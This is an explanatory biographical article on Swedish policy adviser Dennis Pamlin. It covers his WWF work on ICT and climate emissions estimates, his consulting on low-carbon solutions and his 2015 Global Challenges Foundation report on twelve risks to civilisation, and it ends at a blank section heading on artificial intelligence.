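# Dennis Pamlin: his career from WWF to global catastrophic risk and climate innovation

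## Work at WWF on information technology and climate, 1999 to 2009

Dennis Pamlin is a Swedish policy adviser who works on climate innovation and global catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of serious damage to human well-being worldwide. He spent about ten years at the conservation organisation WWF, where he tried to persuade governments and technology companies that computers and telecoms networks could prevent far more carbon dioxide emissions than they cause. Outside climate policy, he is known mostly for managing a 2015 report on twelve risks to civilisation for the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm. He also founded a consultancy, 21st Century Frontiers.

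### Training and sources

Most of what is on record about Pamlin's early career comes from Pamlin himself. In a short biography on his website, which he invites anyone to reuse, he gives his background as engineering, industrial economy and marketing, but names no university, degree or year. Other organisations have reused the biography. Asteroid Day's *Dennis Pamlin*, a profile published by a campaign about asteroid impacts, repeats much of the text, so it does not independently confirm his account.

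The biography gives his title from 1999 to 2009 as "Global Policy Advisor for WWF". In August 2002, Capdevila (2002) called him "policy adviser at WWF-Sweden" in *Info Technology as Tool for Sustainable Development*, an article for the news agency IPS. A paper that GeSI and WWF (2002) submitted that December lists him as "Global Policy Advisor, WWF Sweden", and separately lists a director of international policy at WWF International. He therefore held the global title while working in the Swedish office. WWF's own documents show him there from 2002 to 2009, but the 1999 starting date comes only from him.

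### The 2002 book

According to Pamlin, WWF began working in 2000 on information and communication technology (ICT), meaning computers, telecoms networks and the services that run on them. He later wrote on his website that the Kyoto climate meeting had convinced him that incremental improvements would not be enough, and that the ICT sector looked best placed to deliver larger changes. He spent a few years pitching this to governments, companies and campaign groups "without much success", then put the ideas into a book.

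The result was WWF Sweden's *Sustainability at the speed of light* (2002), a 197-page collection that Pamlin edited and partly wrote. WWF released it days before the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg. Pamlin opens by rejecting both the view that ICT will end hunger, solve transport problems and revive democracy, and the view that it will bring faster resource use, new toxic materials and a wider gap between rich and poor. WWF's *A common sense review of the future shaped by ICT/IT*, the web page that presents the book, describes ICT as "a catalyst that can speed up current negative trends" or help a shift towards sustainable development, and says that decisions taken now influence which happens.

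On this view, the technology does not inherently help or harm the environment. Cheap communication accelerates whatever an economy already rewards, so tax, transport and procurement policy matter more than the hardware. The claim's weakness is that almost any outcome would fit it. Pamlin did give a date, though, telling IPS that the world would know before the end of the decade whether ICT was serving sustainable development or only "influential groups" seeking short-term gains.

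The chapters are by specialists in different fields. Mona Afifi and the Swedish politician Anders Wijkman co-wrote one on the digital divide. Capdevila reported their observations that Manhattan had more internet users than Africa, that Finland had more than Latin America and the Caribbean, and that most Indian villages still had no working telephone. Pamlin concluded that governments should tackle the digital gap together with the older economic gap.

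Lund University lists another chapter, *Can virtual meetings replace business travel?* (2002), among its research output. Its subtitle, "Recycle OK, but leave my frequent flyer miles alone!", points to a largely non-technical obstacle, travellers' fondness for their perks. Elsewhere, the book covers remote control of heating in buildings and satellite tracking of illegal logging, and it arrives at seven strategic areas for action, including goods transport and patterns of consumption. Pamlin himself emphasised structural change. In his view, the effects of ICT had so far been only marginal, and the large gains would come when rich countries moved from supplying material goods to supplying services.

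### Taking the idea to institutions

Pamlin later wrote that most people agreed with the book but very few felt they could do anything about it. He spent the following years trying to persuade others to include ICT in their strategies.

The first attempt was a joint submission to the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations process that had so far treated ICT mainly as a social and economic matter. WWF and the Global e-Sustainability Initiative (GeSI), an alliance of 14 telecoms members including BT, Ericsson and Vodafone, submitted it on 20 December 2002. Pamlin wrote it with Chris Tuppen of BT, who chaired GeSI. WWF and GeSI asked the summit to add the environmental effects of the "knowledge society" as a new theme. They also wanted the World Trade Organization, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the regional development banks to commit to presenting strategies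 for ICT and sustainable development by 2005, and governments to commit to having policy instruments in place by the same year.

Pamlin later said he was surprised that the policymakers were willing to acknowledge the potential of ICT. The results are less clear. The slide deck *ICT and reduction of CO2* (Pamlin, 2005) quotes summit language encouraging governments, civil society and companies to start programmes "for sustainable production and consumption". This is close in spirit to what he and Tuppen had asked for, but the passage sets no deadline and gives no institution a task.

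A timeline for 2003 in the same slides also lists reporting guidelines for the telecoms sector under the Global Reporting Initiative, which sets standards for companies' sustainability reports, and an ICT strategy for the Swedish government. Each gets only one line in his own presentation, so it is hard to judge how much he contributed to either.

The partnership with ETNO, the association of European telecoms operators, is better documented. Pamlin said the operators brought working examples, business credibility and contacts in Brussels. He said WWF was involved because "Otherwise it is only business", and people assume that business only wants to make money. The aim was for three departments of the European Commission to have their own strategies on ICT and climate change, with supporting policies in place by 2006.

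Pamlin and Katalin Szomolányi of Magyar Telekom led the project, as ETNO and WWF state in the Hungarian edition of its report. That report, a "roadmap" called *Saving the climate @ the speed of light*, proposed that ICT should save the European Union 50 million tonnes of CO2 a year by 2010. (Szomolányi dates it to 2006, a later WWF paper to 2005.) Szomolányi (2008), in *Saving the Climate @ the Speed of Light*, broke the total down for a conference in London:

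| Measure | Assumed uptake | Saving, million tonnes of CO2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Video-conferencing | Replaces 20% of business travel | 22 |
| Flexible working | 10% of employees | 22 |
| Audio-conferencing | Replaces one meeting a year | 2.1 |
| Virtual answering machines | 20% of households | 1.03 |
| Online billing | None given | At least 0.49 |
| Web-based tax returns | None given | At least 0.20 |

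The first two rows make up 44 of the 50 million tonnes, so the roadmap depends mainly on travel and commuting. In the video-conferencing row, replacing 20% of business travel saves 22 million tonnes. This implies that all business travel produces about 110 million, and that every further tenth moved to video would save another 11 million. The estimate assumes that a fifth of the trips disappear and no other trips replace them. The underlying studies came from Deutsche Telekom, British Telecom and Magyar Telekom, working with research partners. The companies sell the services in question, which doesn't make the numbers wrong but is a reason to want an outside check on the 20%.

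In June 2008, Szomolányi listed the slow pace of policy among the difficulties. The Commission had announced a "green role" for ICT a month earlier, but chose to start with power generation and distribution, buildings and lighting. That first list did not include meetings and flexible working, which accounted for almost all of the 50 million tonnes.

### A billion tonnes

The next project was global and twenty times larger. In 2007 WWF formed a partnership with the computer company HP and disclosed that HP was sponsoring the report the partnership would produce. WWF's plan, *Identifying the first 1,000,000,000 tonnes of CO2 reductions using ICT solutions*, named Pamlin as supervisor and the consultant Suzanne Påhlman as project leader. A billion tonnes was about a thirtieth of the world's CO2 emissions in 2006.

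The plan sorted candidate solutions into eleven categories:

- virtual meetings
- replacing materials with digital services, such as music downloads
- flexible work
- intelligent heating, lighting and cooling
- better urban planning
- more efficient transport
- e-government
- efficiency in existing businesses
- better information
- smaller offices
- spin-offs, such as laptop batteries that end up in electric cars

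To count the tonnes of emissions saved, the team would take existing projects, have an independent party verify their savings, and scale them up. WWF left the choice of scaling factor to experts, potential customers and policymakers. Most of the uncertainty comes from that step, because a verified saving in one office is weak evidence of how many other offices will copy it.

In WWF's *From coal power plants to smart buildings at the speed of light* (2008), a preview for the World Economic Forum that January, Pamlin and Påhlman gave a range from a "first step" of 250 million tonnes to a "transformational step" of 2,500 million, the latter based on buildings that produce more energy than they use. Of the larger figure, 1,400 million tonnes would arise in other countries, through exports from China and the spread of low-carbon lifestyles. Pamlin and Påhlman described the numbers as rough estimates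 and "inspiration for a vision".

WWF released the strategy on 7 June 2008 as *Outline for the first global IT strategy for CO2 reductions*. The analysis came from a longer background paper, which Pamlin credited to WWF and the consultancy Ecofys. The eleven categories had become ten solutions, all using existing technology. In *Size matters*, the blog post announcing the strategy, Pamlin (2008) explained that the team had deliberately not looked for the largest possible short-term cut, because that would have favoured quick efficiency gains over what he calls transformative solutions. These are products or systems that meet a need in a new way with far fewer emissions.

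Judging by HP's forecast for its video rooms, most of the billion tonnes would have had to come from the other nine, not from virtual meetings. HP expected the rooms to save about 20,000 international trips and at least 32,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, or 1.6 tonnes a trip. At that rate, saving a billion tonnes would take 625 million cancelled trips a year. Pamlin still promoted virtual meetings. In a press release of March 2009, WWF (2009) quoted his proposal for a global network of more than 4,000 video studios, which he said would cost less than one and a half aeroplanes.

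Twelve days after the WWF strategy, GeSI and the Climate Group, a non-profit, published a larger estimate. *SMART 2020* (2008), with analysis by the consultancy McKinsey, put the possible savings at up to 7.8 billion tonnes a year by 2020. Replacing physical goods and travel with virtual equivalents made up only 6% of that. Pamlin welcomed the study and thought its numbers supported the earlier work, but he complained that it stopped at the easiest savings, which could lock in high-carbon systems. Linear models, he wrote, "are good for inspiration, but they should not be used to guide investments", a criticism that could also apply to the ETNO table.

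### Companies as solution providers

The idea behind these reports, which Pamlin kept for the rest of his career, was to judge a company as a solution provider, by the problems its products solve for others as well as by its own emissions. In 2008 he said that the ICT sector caused about 2% of the world's CO2 emissions, and he was impatient with conferences that discussed little except that 2% when the sector could help with the other 98%. He argued that a company with good solutions might even have to show that its own emissions must rise for total emissions to fall.

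The argument holds if the savings are real and the company caused them; otherwise, a polluter can use it as an excuse. HP's white paper of June 2008 used the WWF work to present HP's own products as climate solutions, which shows how close the research was to marketing. Pamlin took the paper as a sign that a major IT company was at last becoming concrete. His project with Ericsson, announced the same month, was better designed on this point because it combined the search for savings among customers with targets for Ericsson's own emissions.

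He also disputed the standard comparison between emissions from ICT and aviation. *ICT and CO2 Emissions* (2008), a POST briefing for the British parliament, put both sectors at about 2%. WWF's *A five-step-plan for a low carbon urban development*, which Pamlin wrote in 2009 with Påhlman and Ericsson's Elaine Weidman, objects that the ICT figure covers manufacture, use and infrastructure, while the airline figure covers only fuel. Counted the same way, aviation would come to roughly 6–10%. This is a good objection. The paper's other headline claim, that ICT often cuts the emissions of a service by 90–99%, compares one service with another and does not account for how much people use the new one.

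### The rebound effect

The main objection concerns that gap. When a service becomes cheaper or faster, people tend to use more of it, or they spend the money and time they save on something else that causes emissions. Economists call this the rebound effect. A firm that replaces a fifth of its flights with video meetings may use the leftover travel budget for other flights. Staff who meet colleagues on another continent by video every week may end up with more people there to visit. If half the saving were lost this way, ETNO's 22 million tonnes would shrink to 11 million, and a large enough rebound would increase emissions overall.

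In the billion-tonne strategy, a solution has "low-carbon feedback" if it cuts emissions directly and also strengthens structures that make further cuts easier. "High-carbon feedback" is the reverse. The 2009 paper gives an example of low-carbon feedback: someone who works from home gets used to virtual meetings, then gives up paper documents, all using the same network. Pamlin warned that "Caution is necessary", because the result depends on how people implement a solution.

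This repeats the catalyst argument of 2002, and it is reasonable as far as it goes. But feedback in Pamlin's sense is about infrastructure, whereas rebound works through prices and spare time and can appear even where the infrastructure is excellent. He also put no number on the feedback when he announced the strategy. Takao Shiino and Makoto Yokozawa, two researchers at Nomura Research Institute in Japan, made a related point in an otherwise glowing letter that Pamlin posted. They wrote that the range of the feedbacks, from local to global and from one industry to several, might have to be defined before anyone could picture them clearly. The ETNO roadmap did list tax and transport policy for revision, and both could limit rebound, even though the calculations left it out.

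GeSI expected the tech sector's own emissions to grow from 0.53 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2002 to 1.43 billion in 2020 without new measures. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecoms, reported in 2024 that the sector's emissions and energy use had increased, as GeSI had expected. ITU and World Benchmarking Alliance's *Greening Digital Companies 2025* (2025) devotes a section to the influence of AI on companies' emissions. Remote work, which featured prominently in the ETNO years, also produces emissions. According to the World Economic Forum's *The carbon footprint of remote work* (2025), emissions from video calls and always-on software can reduce the climate benefit of less commuting, though better habits could cut the footprint of digital work by up to half. The 7.8 billion tonnes of savings are much harder to check than the sector's own emissions, because avoided emissions,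 such as those from a flight that did not take place, cannot be measured directly. Pamlin later worked on a method for counting them.

### Trade and investment in the emerging economies

The billion-tonne plan assumed that much of the coming decades' growth would happen in countries such as China and India. Pamlin had been working on that premise for some time through WWF's Trade and Investment Programme, which he says he initiated in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In a foreword written with the programme's head, Alistair Schorn, Pamlin (2009) traced the programme to WWF's preparations for the World Trade Organization's 1999 meeting in Seattle. WWF had concluded that the reforms under discussion were too small. It decided to stop concentrating on the WTO's faults and to work with the emerging economies on trade rules that would favour sustainable goods, using staff based in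 those countries. According to Pamlin's 2005 timeline, WWF hired people in China, Brazil and South Africa in 2004.

The programme's main report on China is *Re-think China's Outward Investment Flows* (Pamlin and Long, 2007). China's direct investment abroad grew by an average of 65.6% a year from 2000 to 2005, much of it in search of oil, minerals and timber. Pamlin and his co-author Long Baijin saw this as a reflection of the whole world economy, rather than the Chinese problem many Western commentators considered it, because so much of what China imported was re-exported as finished goods. Over 70% of the timber it bought from Southeast Asia, for example, went on to the United States and the European Union as furniture. They therefore placed the main responsibility on rich consumers, while holding China responsible for how its investments affected the countries that supplied it. They argued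 that if rich countries invested in resource-efficient services, more of China's investment would go into technology and less into mines.

The report is stronger as a diagnosis than as a forecast, since it doesn't estimate how much Chinese investment would shift, or how fast. A later paper from the programme, by the Indian trade official Sanjay Kumar, was more closely tied to a negotiation. Kumar had helped drive a proposal at the World Trade Organization to open trade in environmental goods project by project, according to the importing country's needs. Pamlin and Schorn backed it in October 2009 as a counterweight to rich governments that used environmental demand to boost their own companies' exports.

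## Independent consulting and the move into global risk, 2010 to 2014

Pamlin left his post at WWF in 2009 but kept working for it. In October 2010 the research firm Gartner announced a study of technology companies it had done with WWF Sweden. The announcement, which Pamlin (2010) reposted in *ICT Solutions for a Smart Low-Carbon Future*, describes him as an "independent consultant working for WWF Sweden". He spent most of the next three years on climate projects for the United Nations and the technology industry. In 2013 he took a post at a new foundation in Stockholm concerned with threats to humanity as a whole.

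### 21st Century Frontiers

Pamlin calls himself the founder of 21st Century Frontiers and says he advises companies, governments and other organisations on economic strategy, technology and innovation, with a focus on sustainability. Neither he nor the records of his projects give a founding date. Asteroid Day's profile of him mentions the firm and lists the Low Carbon Leaders Project, which he directed from 2010 to 2013, as current work. If the whole profile dates from those years, the firm existed by 2013.

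The earliest dated record of Pamlin's firm, 21st Century Frontiers, is from January 2014. *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), the report that Pamlin managed for the Global Challenges Foundation, lists Madeleine Enarsson, "Transformative Catalyst, 21st Century Frontiers", among the participants in two workshops that month. She is his only colleague at the firm named in these records, which don't explain her title. The firm's clients are also hard to identify because Pamlin says that many of his most interesting projects are still confidential.

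### The Low Carbon Leaders Project

In the United Nations Global Compact, companies commit to principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Pamlin wrote on his blog on 24 June 2010 that participants at the Compact's summit had heard about the Low Carbon Leaders Project that day, and that he looked forward to leading it. The project was part of the Compact's climate initiative, Caring for Climate. WWF and the shipping company A.P. Moller-Maersk supported it, and an organisation called Global Initiatives ran the secretariat. Stefan Henningsson, the head of WWF Sweden's climate programme, sat on the steering group, so Pamlin was still working with his former colleagues.

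The project aimed to shift attention from polluters to companies as solution providers. That September, the International Institute for Sustainable Development's notice *UN Global Compact and WWF are collaborating on a "Low-Carbon Leaders Project"* (2010) described an open platform for collecting solutions, with tools for calculating their results and policy ideas for speeding them up. UN Global Compact's *New Report Shows the Way to Low-Carbon Revolution* (2010) confirms that Pamlin was the project's director when its main report came out in Mexico City on 4 October. Pamlin is the only source for the end date of 2013.

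The report describes twelve solutions. One is to replace printed matter with e-books. Another, "Moving the sun", is to grow organic vegetables in sunny regions such as Africa, eat most of them locally and send the surplus to richer markets on low-emission ships. To illustrate a transformative solution, the Global Compact chose lighting, which used about 19% of the world's electricity. Compact fluorescent and LED bulbs could save up to 630 million tonnes of CO2 a year. The saving is large, but lighting is an odd example and fits Pamlin's definition less well than e-books do, because an LED bulb goes into the same socket as the old one and does the same job more efficiently.

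### How rough the estimates are

In *Transformative Solution Leadership*, Pamlin estimates that the solutions avoided more than 600 million tonnes of CO2 in 2009, or around 2% of the world's annual emissions. He calls this figure "a rough estimate". He expects the cumulative total to reach 10 to 20 billion tonnes by 2020, which he describes as "conservative".

The 2009 figure covers only the solutions for which data exist, which would make it too low. But a more serious uncertainty could make it too high. As with the WWF estimates, someone has to guess what people would have emitted otherwise. The European Union, for example, began phasing out incandescent bulbs in September 2009, so many households would soon have bought efficient bulbs whatever retailers did. A retailer that took credit for all the savings would be claiming too much. The bulb's manufacturer could also claim the same tonnes,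 and adding the two claims together would count them twice.

The projection includes a guess about growth. At a constant 600 million tonnes a year, the solutions would have saved 6 gigatonnes over ten years. Saving 10 to 20 gigatonnes would take an average of 1 to 2 gigatonnes a year, or about 1.7 to 3.3 times the 2009 rate. That growth is not unreasonable for young technologies, but it is hard to call the range "conservative" when its upper end is twice its lower end.

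The figures for the project's web platform are even looser. Pamlin said at the launch that it had gathered 40 solutions in a few days, and that these were already saving almost 8 million tonnes and could save more than a billion in 2020. That would be about a 125-fold increase in a decade.

Pamlin wrote that the "real potential" of the twelve solutions lay in helping to shift society's attention towards companies that solve problems, and he regarded the tonnes saved as secondary. Similarly, in August 2010 he had praised Donella Meadows's book *Thinking in Systems* and complained that public debate was mostly about numbers such as taxes and standards and hardly ever about the goal of the system. But readers of a report that opens with hundreds of millions of tonnes are likely to want to check the figure, and in 2010 there was no agreed way to do so. The report itself includes a call for a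 standard method of calculating and reporting such savings.

Pamlin was also lead author of a companion paper on that problem, *Transformative Calculations*. Pamlin, in *Transformative transparency*, a web page that lists his work from this period, summarises the three working terms it uses:

- A "total emissions approach" counts a company's positive and negative effects together.
- "Low-carbon market opportunities" are the emissions that customers could avoid by using the company's products.
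- A "climate positive" company helps society avoid more emissions than it causes across its whole value chain, from its own chimneys and the energy it buys to its suppliers and the use of its products.

The last of these requires a company's avoided emissions to exceed the emissions it causes. Avoided emissions are harder to check, and a modest error in them can reverse the result. Suppose a company causes 1 million tonnes of emissions and claims to have avoided 1.2 million. If the true saving is 20% lower than claimed, it is 960,000 tonnes, and the company is not climate positive. The paper was an overview of the options, and its terms were still provisional.

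### Technology companies, cities and China

Pamlin also worked with GeSI to get ICT into the UN climate negotiations. He lists himself as project leader for the Guadalajara declaration, which GeSI and the Mexican government presented at the Cancún climate conference in December 2010. More than 40 companies and organisations from over 20 countries supported it. The press release credits GeSI and its members with leading the work and doesn't mention Pamlin, so the evidence for his role is his own account.

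The declaration called for a dedicated "work stream" on low-carbon ICT in the negotiations, and the organisers planned a first meeting in South Africa early in 2011. The companies had so far been promised only further talks, but Pamlin was delighted and wrote that ICT could "from now on" be part of the global climate agenda.

Pamlin was more critical of the industry in the Gartner study, which he wrote with the firm's Simon Mingay. Of the 28 companies they invited, 19 agreed to take part, and IBM, Fujitsu, HP, Cisco and BT ranked highest. Pamlin said he was surprised by the lack of disruptive innovation, and he and Mingay complained that the industry was still basking in the "afterglow" of *SMART 2020*, GeSI's 2008 estimate of the emissions ICT could save. They also found that the industry had made only a limited attempt to measure the benefits of its products and "no attempt at all" to understand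 rebound effects. Rebound effects were also the main weakness in Pamlin's own estimates at WWF, and he stated the problem more bluntly in the Gartner study than in any of them.

Alongside this work, Pamlin was developing a Low Carbon City Development Index, which Asteroid Day's profile calls the first of its kind, and he posted a leaflet about it in September 2010. He was also a senior associate at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a large state research institution in Beijing. That connection continued into his work on global risk, and in their 2015 report Pamlin and Armstrong thank Pan Jiahua, who directed the Academy's institute for urban and environmental studies.

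### The Global Challenges Foundation

László Szombatfalvy, who set up the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012, was born in Budapest in 1927. According to the foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*, he studied law and then art, became a professional illusionist, and fled to Sweden in 1956, the year of the Hungarian uprising. He went to business school there, began buying shares and became one of the most successful private investors in the world. He was known for his method of calculating the risk of a share.

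In a 2009 book, *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time*, Szombatfalvy applied the same habits to environmental damage, climate change, weapons of mass destruction and extreme poverty. InDepthNews (2017) also traces the Foundation's approach to his risk analysis as an investor. He thought politicians underestimated dangers that were unlikely but very large. An investor who makes that mistake can do well for years and then lose everything. The comparison is limited, because an investor can learn from decades of share prices and spread money over many companies, while nobody has a record of civilisations destroyed by nuclear war from which to estimate the odds.

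Pamlin (2013) reposted the press release of 25 March 2013 that publicly introduced the Foundation, under the title *Global Challenges Foundation now official*. By then Szombatfalvy had given about 250 million Swedish kronor (€29 million) and promised the same again if needed. The Foundation's later history lists his donation as 500 million kronor in 2012, which seems to include the promised half. Margot Wallström, a former EU commissioner, and Johan Rockström, director of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, joined the board.

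The Foundation wanted to make it easier for decision-makers within the existing world order to agree on measures against the largest risks. It also wanted to speed up the creation of a "global legal system" that could manage such problems better. The second aim is much more ambitious, because governments would have to accept binding decisions from a higher authority.

The same press release names Pamlin as the Foundation's project manager and is the earliest dated evidence of his post. It says that the Foundation "has also engaged" him, so he was hired by 25 March 2013. By February 2015 his full title was Executive Project Manager Global Risks.

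### From climate extremes to global risk

The next dated step in Pamlin's career was a workshop in Chicago on 26 August 2013 with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine that runs the Doomsday Clock. The workshop covered unlikely but extreme climate outcomes, out of concern that climate reports focused on likely outcomes and left out the far end of the probability distribution. For instance, the UN's climate panel calls a result "likely" if it has at least a 66% chance, so a "likely range" can leave out as much as a third of the probability.

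The omission matters because a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a large chance of a moderate one. In an invented example, climate damage has a 95% chance of being $1 trillion and a 5% chance of being $100 trillion. The likely case adds $0.95 trillion to the expected loss and the unlikely case adds $5 trillion, so a report that covered only the likely case would miss more than four-fifths of the total.

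The economist Martin Weitzman had made a stronger version of this argument in 2009. He showed that the extremes can dominate the calculation if their probability shrinks too slowly as the damage grows. William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that this happens only under restrictive conditions. Pamlin and Armstrong include both papers in their bibliography. Whoever is right, scientists have the least evidence about the extremes, so the answer depends heavily on a probability that nobody can estimate well.

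This clearly links Pamlin's old subject to his new one, since extreme climate change is itself a global catastrophic risk. It is less clear why he made the move. The Chicago workshop can't have prompted it, because he had already been at the Foundation for at least five months, and the short biography on his website doesn't mention the Foundation. He had written about large dangers before, warning in a 2006 article that Western companies and governments were pushing the world "toward a war over natural resources", but his remedy then was to use resources more efficiently. He may simply have liked the offer, or he may have come to see climate change as one of several comparable threats.

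### Oxford and London, January 2014

On 14 January 2014 Pamlin took a draft list of risks to a meeting at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University that studied threats to human survival. Its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had made it possible for the two organisations to work together, though he isn't listed as a participant. Eight of the 17 people present belonged to the institute, including Stuart Armstrong, Toby Ord, Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler. Seth Baum and Robert de Neufville came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. Most of the others worked on sustainability or finance.

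The programme ran from 9:30 to 4:30. One early session was about who worked on threats to human existence and "who wants to cancel the apocalypse?" Another was about what the draft was missing, especially from emerging countries. Before lunch the group discussed "infinite impacts", the Foundation's term for outcomes such as the end of human life, and how to present them so policymakers would take them seriously. The afternoon was for probabilities. The agenda includes the question "Who can provide an estimation of the risk" for both established and emerging risks, which suggests that many of the numbers were still missing 13 months before the report came out. Natural risks and policy risks shared the last half-hour before the closing discussion of next steps and funding.

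The meeting the next day, at the London office of the reinsurer Munich Re, was much smaller. Pamlin and Enarsson met Oliver Bettis, a pricing actuary at the company, Liang Yin of the consultancy Towers Watson, Nick Silver of the Climate Bonds Initiative and Jennifer Morgan of the Finance Lab. They had three hours to compare the Oxford list with the risks that actuaries already tracked, and to discuss how actuaries could include infinite impacts in their ordinary work. Actuaries were a sensible group to ask because they price rare disasters. The question was still hard for them, because an insurer's losses are limited to what its policies cover and there would be nobody to pay if civilisation ended.

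The agendas list the questions but not the answers, so they don't show who changed whose mind. The participants' later roles are easier to trace. Armstrong became Pamlin's co-author, and Baum helped with the method for choosing the risks. Pamlin and Armstrong also thank several people who attended neither meeting, including the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, the virologist Nathan Wolfe and Kennette Benedict, who ran the *Bulletin*.

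Pamlin also kept up his connection with actuaries. His *Major Global Risks Workshop with Actuaries (IFoA)* introduces a workshop with the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the British professional body, on risks that could severely affect billions of people. The Institute and the Foundation sponsored an international assessment of climate risk led by the British government's climate envoy, David King, which held its first listed meeting at Harvard in November 2014. *Climate Change*, by King, Schrag and colleagues, lists chapters on abrupt or irreversible changes and on how scientists' fear of error affects risk assessment, so a government-backed project was now addressing the concern of the Chicago workshop. Pamlin, Enarsson and Bettis attended the project's London meeting in April 2015, Enarsson for the Foundation and Pamlin under a new title, Senior Adviser, Global Risk.

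## The 2015 report on twelve risks to civilisation

The Global Challenges Foundation published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* in February 2015. Several people wrote it, so not everything in it is Pamlin's view. According to its credits, Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote the long chapter on the twelve risks, including the pages on artificial intelligence (AI), under Pamlin's direction. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute led the literature review and helped develop the selection method. Pamlin managed the project and "wrote and edited the rest of the report", which covers the definitions, the probabilities and the proposals.

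Pamlin's website lists him as "author with Stuart Armstrong" of *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation (Executive Summary)*. This is accurate but omits that the account of AI is Armstrong's.

### Infinite impact and its threshold

Pamlin uses "infinite impact" to mean either the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering with no recovery. He defines collapse as a drastic, worldwide and lasting fall in population and in political, economic and social complexity. He compares infinite impact to "risk of ruin", the term in insurance and finance for losing all of one's capital. Society carries on after a company is ruined, but after an infinite impact nobody would be left to recover, or the survivors would have no way to do so.

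The "infinite impact threshold" is an impact large enough to start a chain of events that could lead to an infinite impact. Pamlin needed this second term because none of the twelve risks is likely to cause an infinite impact directly, and some physically can't. A nuclear war that killed two billion people would leave several billion alive. Their future would depend on food, politics, how many technical skills survived and whether another disaster struck while they were weak. They would also have to rebuild without the easily mined coal and oil that powered the first industrial revolution, though they would have plenty of refined aluminium.

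Experts suggested the rapid death of two billion people as a provisional threshold. The report doesn't apply this threshold consistently. In the passage on excluded risks, the criterion is two billion people "negatively affected", and in the discussion of ecosystems it is two billion people suffering. Pamlin points out elsewhere in the report that about two billion people already lived in poverty, so on the loosest reading the world had crossed the threshold before he began the report.

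The category is partly based on Nick Bostrom's "existential risk", which covers threats to the survival or long-term potential of intelligent life that originated on Earth. Pamlin wanted a shorter list that policymakers could use, limited to risks that people can do something about.

### Choosing the twelve

The selection had six steps:

1. Search the academic literature.
2. Keep only the works whose estimates allow for an infinite impact.
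3. Compare the results with the priorities of leading organisations.
4. Remove any risk if people can affect neither its probability nor its impact.
5. Ask experts to review what remains.
6. Draw up the final list.

Baum's bibliography had 178 entries. The team identified 40 publications in it that surveyed several risks, and obtained 22 of them. They also read ten annual risk reports from the World Economic Forum, which they counted as one source. Climate change came up in 21 sources, nuclear war in 18 and AI in 11. The team then did a similar count for 19 organisations, chosen from an initial 180.

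These counts measure how often people discuss a risk, which is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. The team also counted generously, treating a passage about nuclear weapons in general as a mention of nuclear war even if the writer might have meant a single bomb.

The report left out risks for three reasons. Tsunamis, chemical pollution and genocide had too limited an impact. Nobody could do anything about a nearby gamma-ray burst, an explosion in space that could destroy life on Earth. Other risks on the list already covered population growth and dangerous physics experiments. Leaving out threats that nobody can prevent makes sense for a list meant to guide action, but it means the twelve are not a complete list of what could end civilisation.

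The workshop participants removed nothing and added one risk, global system collapse, while acknowledging that little research could yet confirm its possible impact. The final list has four groups:

- **Current risks:** extreme climate change, nuclear war, global pandemic, ecological catastrophe and global system collapse.
- **Exogenic risks**, which start outside human control: major asteroid impact and super-volcano.
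- **Emerging risks:** synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI and unknown consequences.
- **Global policy risk:** future bad global governance.

Pamlin says peer-reviewed studies estimate the probability of an infinite impact for each of the twelve risks, but his probability chapter has no such estimate for ecological catastrophe, global system collapse or bad governance.

### The probabilities

The estimates cover the next 100 years, except for extreme climate change, where Pamlin uses 200 years because the effects take longer to arrive. He chose a long period because small annual risks add up. An event with a 1% chance each year has a 63.4% chance of happening at least once in a century. The last column below shows the probability of an infinite impact divided by the probability of reaching the threshold, a calculation that is not in the report.

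| Risk | Reaching the threshold | Infinite impact | Implied chance that the first leads to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change (200 years) | 5% | 0.01% | 1 in 500 |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | Not available | – |
| Global system collapse | Not available | Not available | – |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 1 in 77 |
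| Super-volcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | 1 in 67 |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% | Close to certain |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% | 1 in 50 |
| Future bad global governance | Not available | Not available | – |

For nuclear war, dividing 0.005% by 5% gives a 0.1% chance that a war reaching the threshold would lead to an infinite impact, meaning permanent collapse or extinction. For a pandemic, the equivalent chance is 0.002%, fifty times lower. Pamlin's explanation is that a disease does not directly damage infrastructure or the rest of the ecosystem, so the survivors would have more to rebuild with. This is a good reason for a lower number, but it doesn't explain the factor of fifty. The pandemic figure is also below the range that appears to be assumed in an endnote, where the chance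 of an infinite impact after two billion deaths is between 0.01% and 10%.

The executive summary calls these numbers "placeholder estimates", which the project would refine in its next phase through simulations, structured surveys of experts and other methods. Some were much better founded than others. Armstrong writes that asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once every 20 million years, or a 0.0005% chance per century. An infinite impact would probably take a larger and rarer object, so the report's estimate of 0.00013% is plausible. The only source for the estimate for unknown consequences is an informal survey from 2008.

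Excluding AI, the estimates for infinite impact add up to about 0.135%. Nearly three-quarters of that comes from unknown consequences, the category that is hardest to estimate. At 10%, AI would be about 74 times as likely to have an infinite impact as all the other risks combined.

### Artificial intelligence

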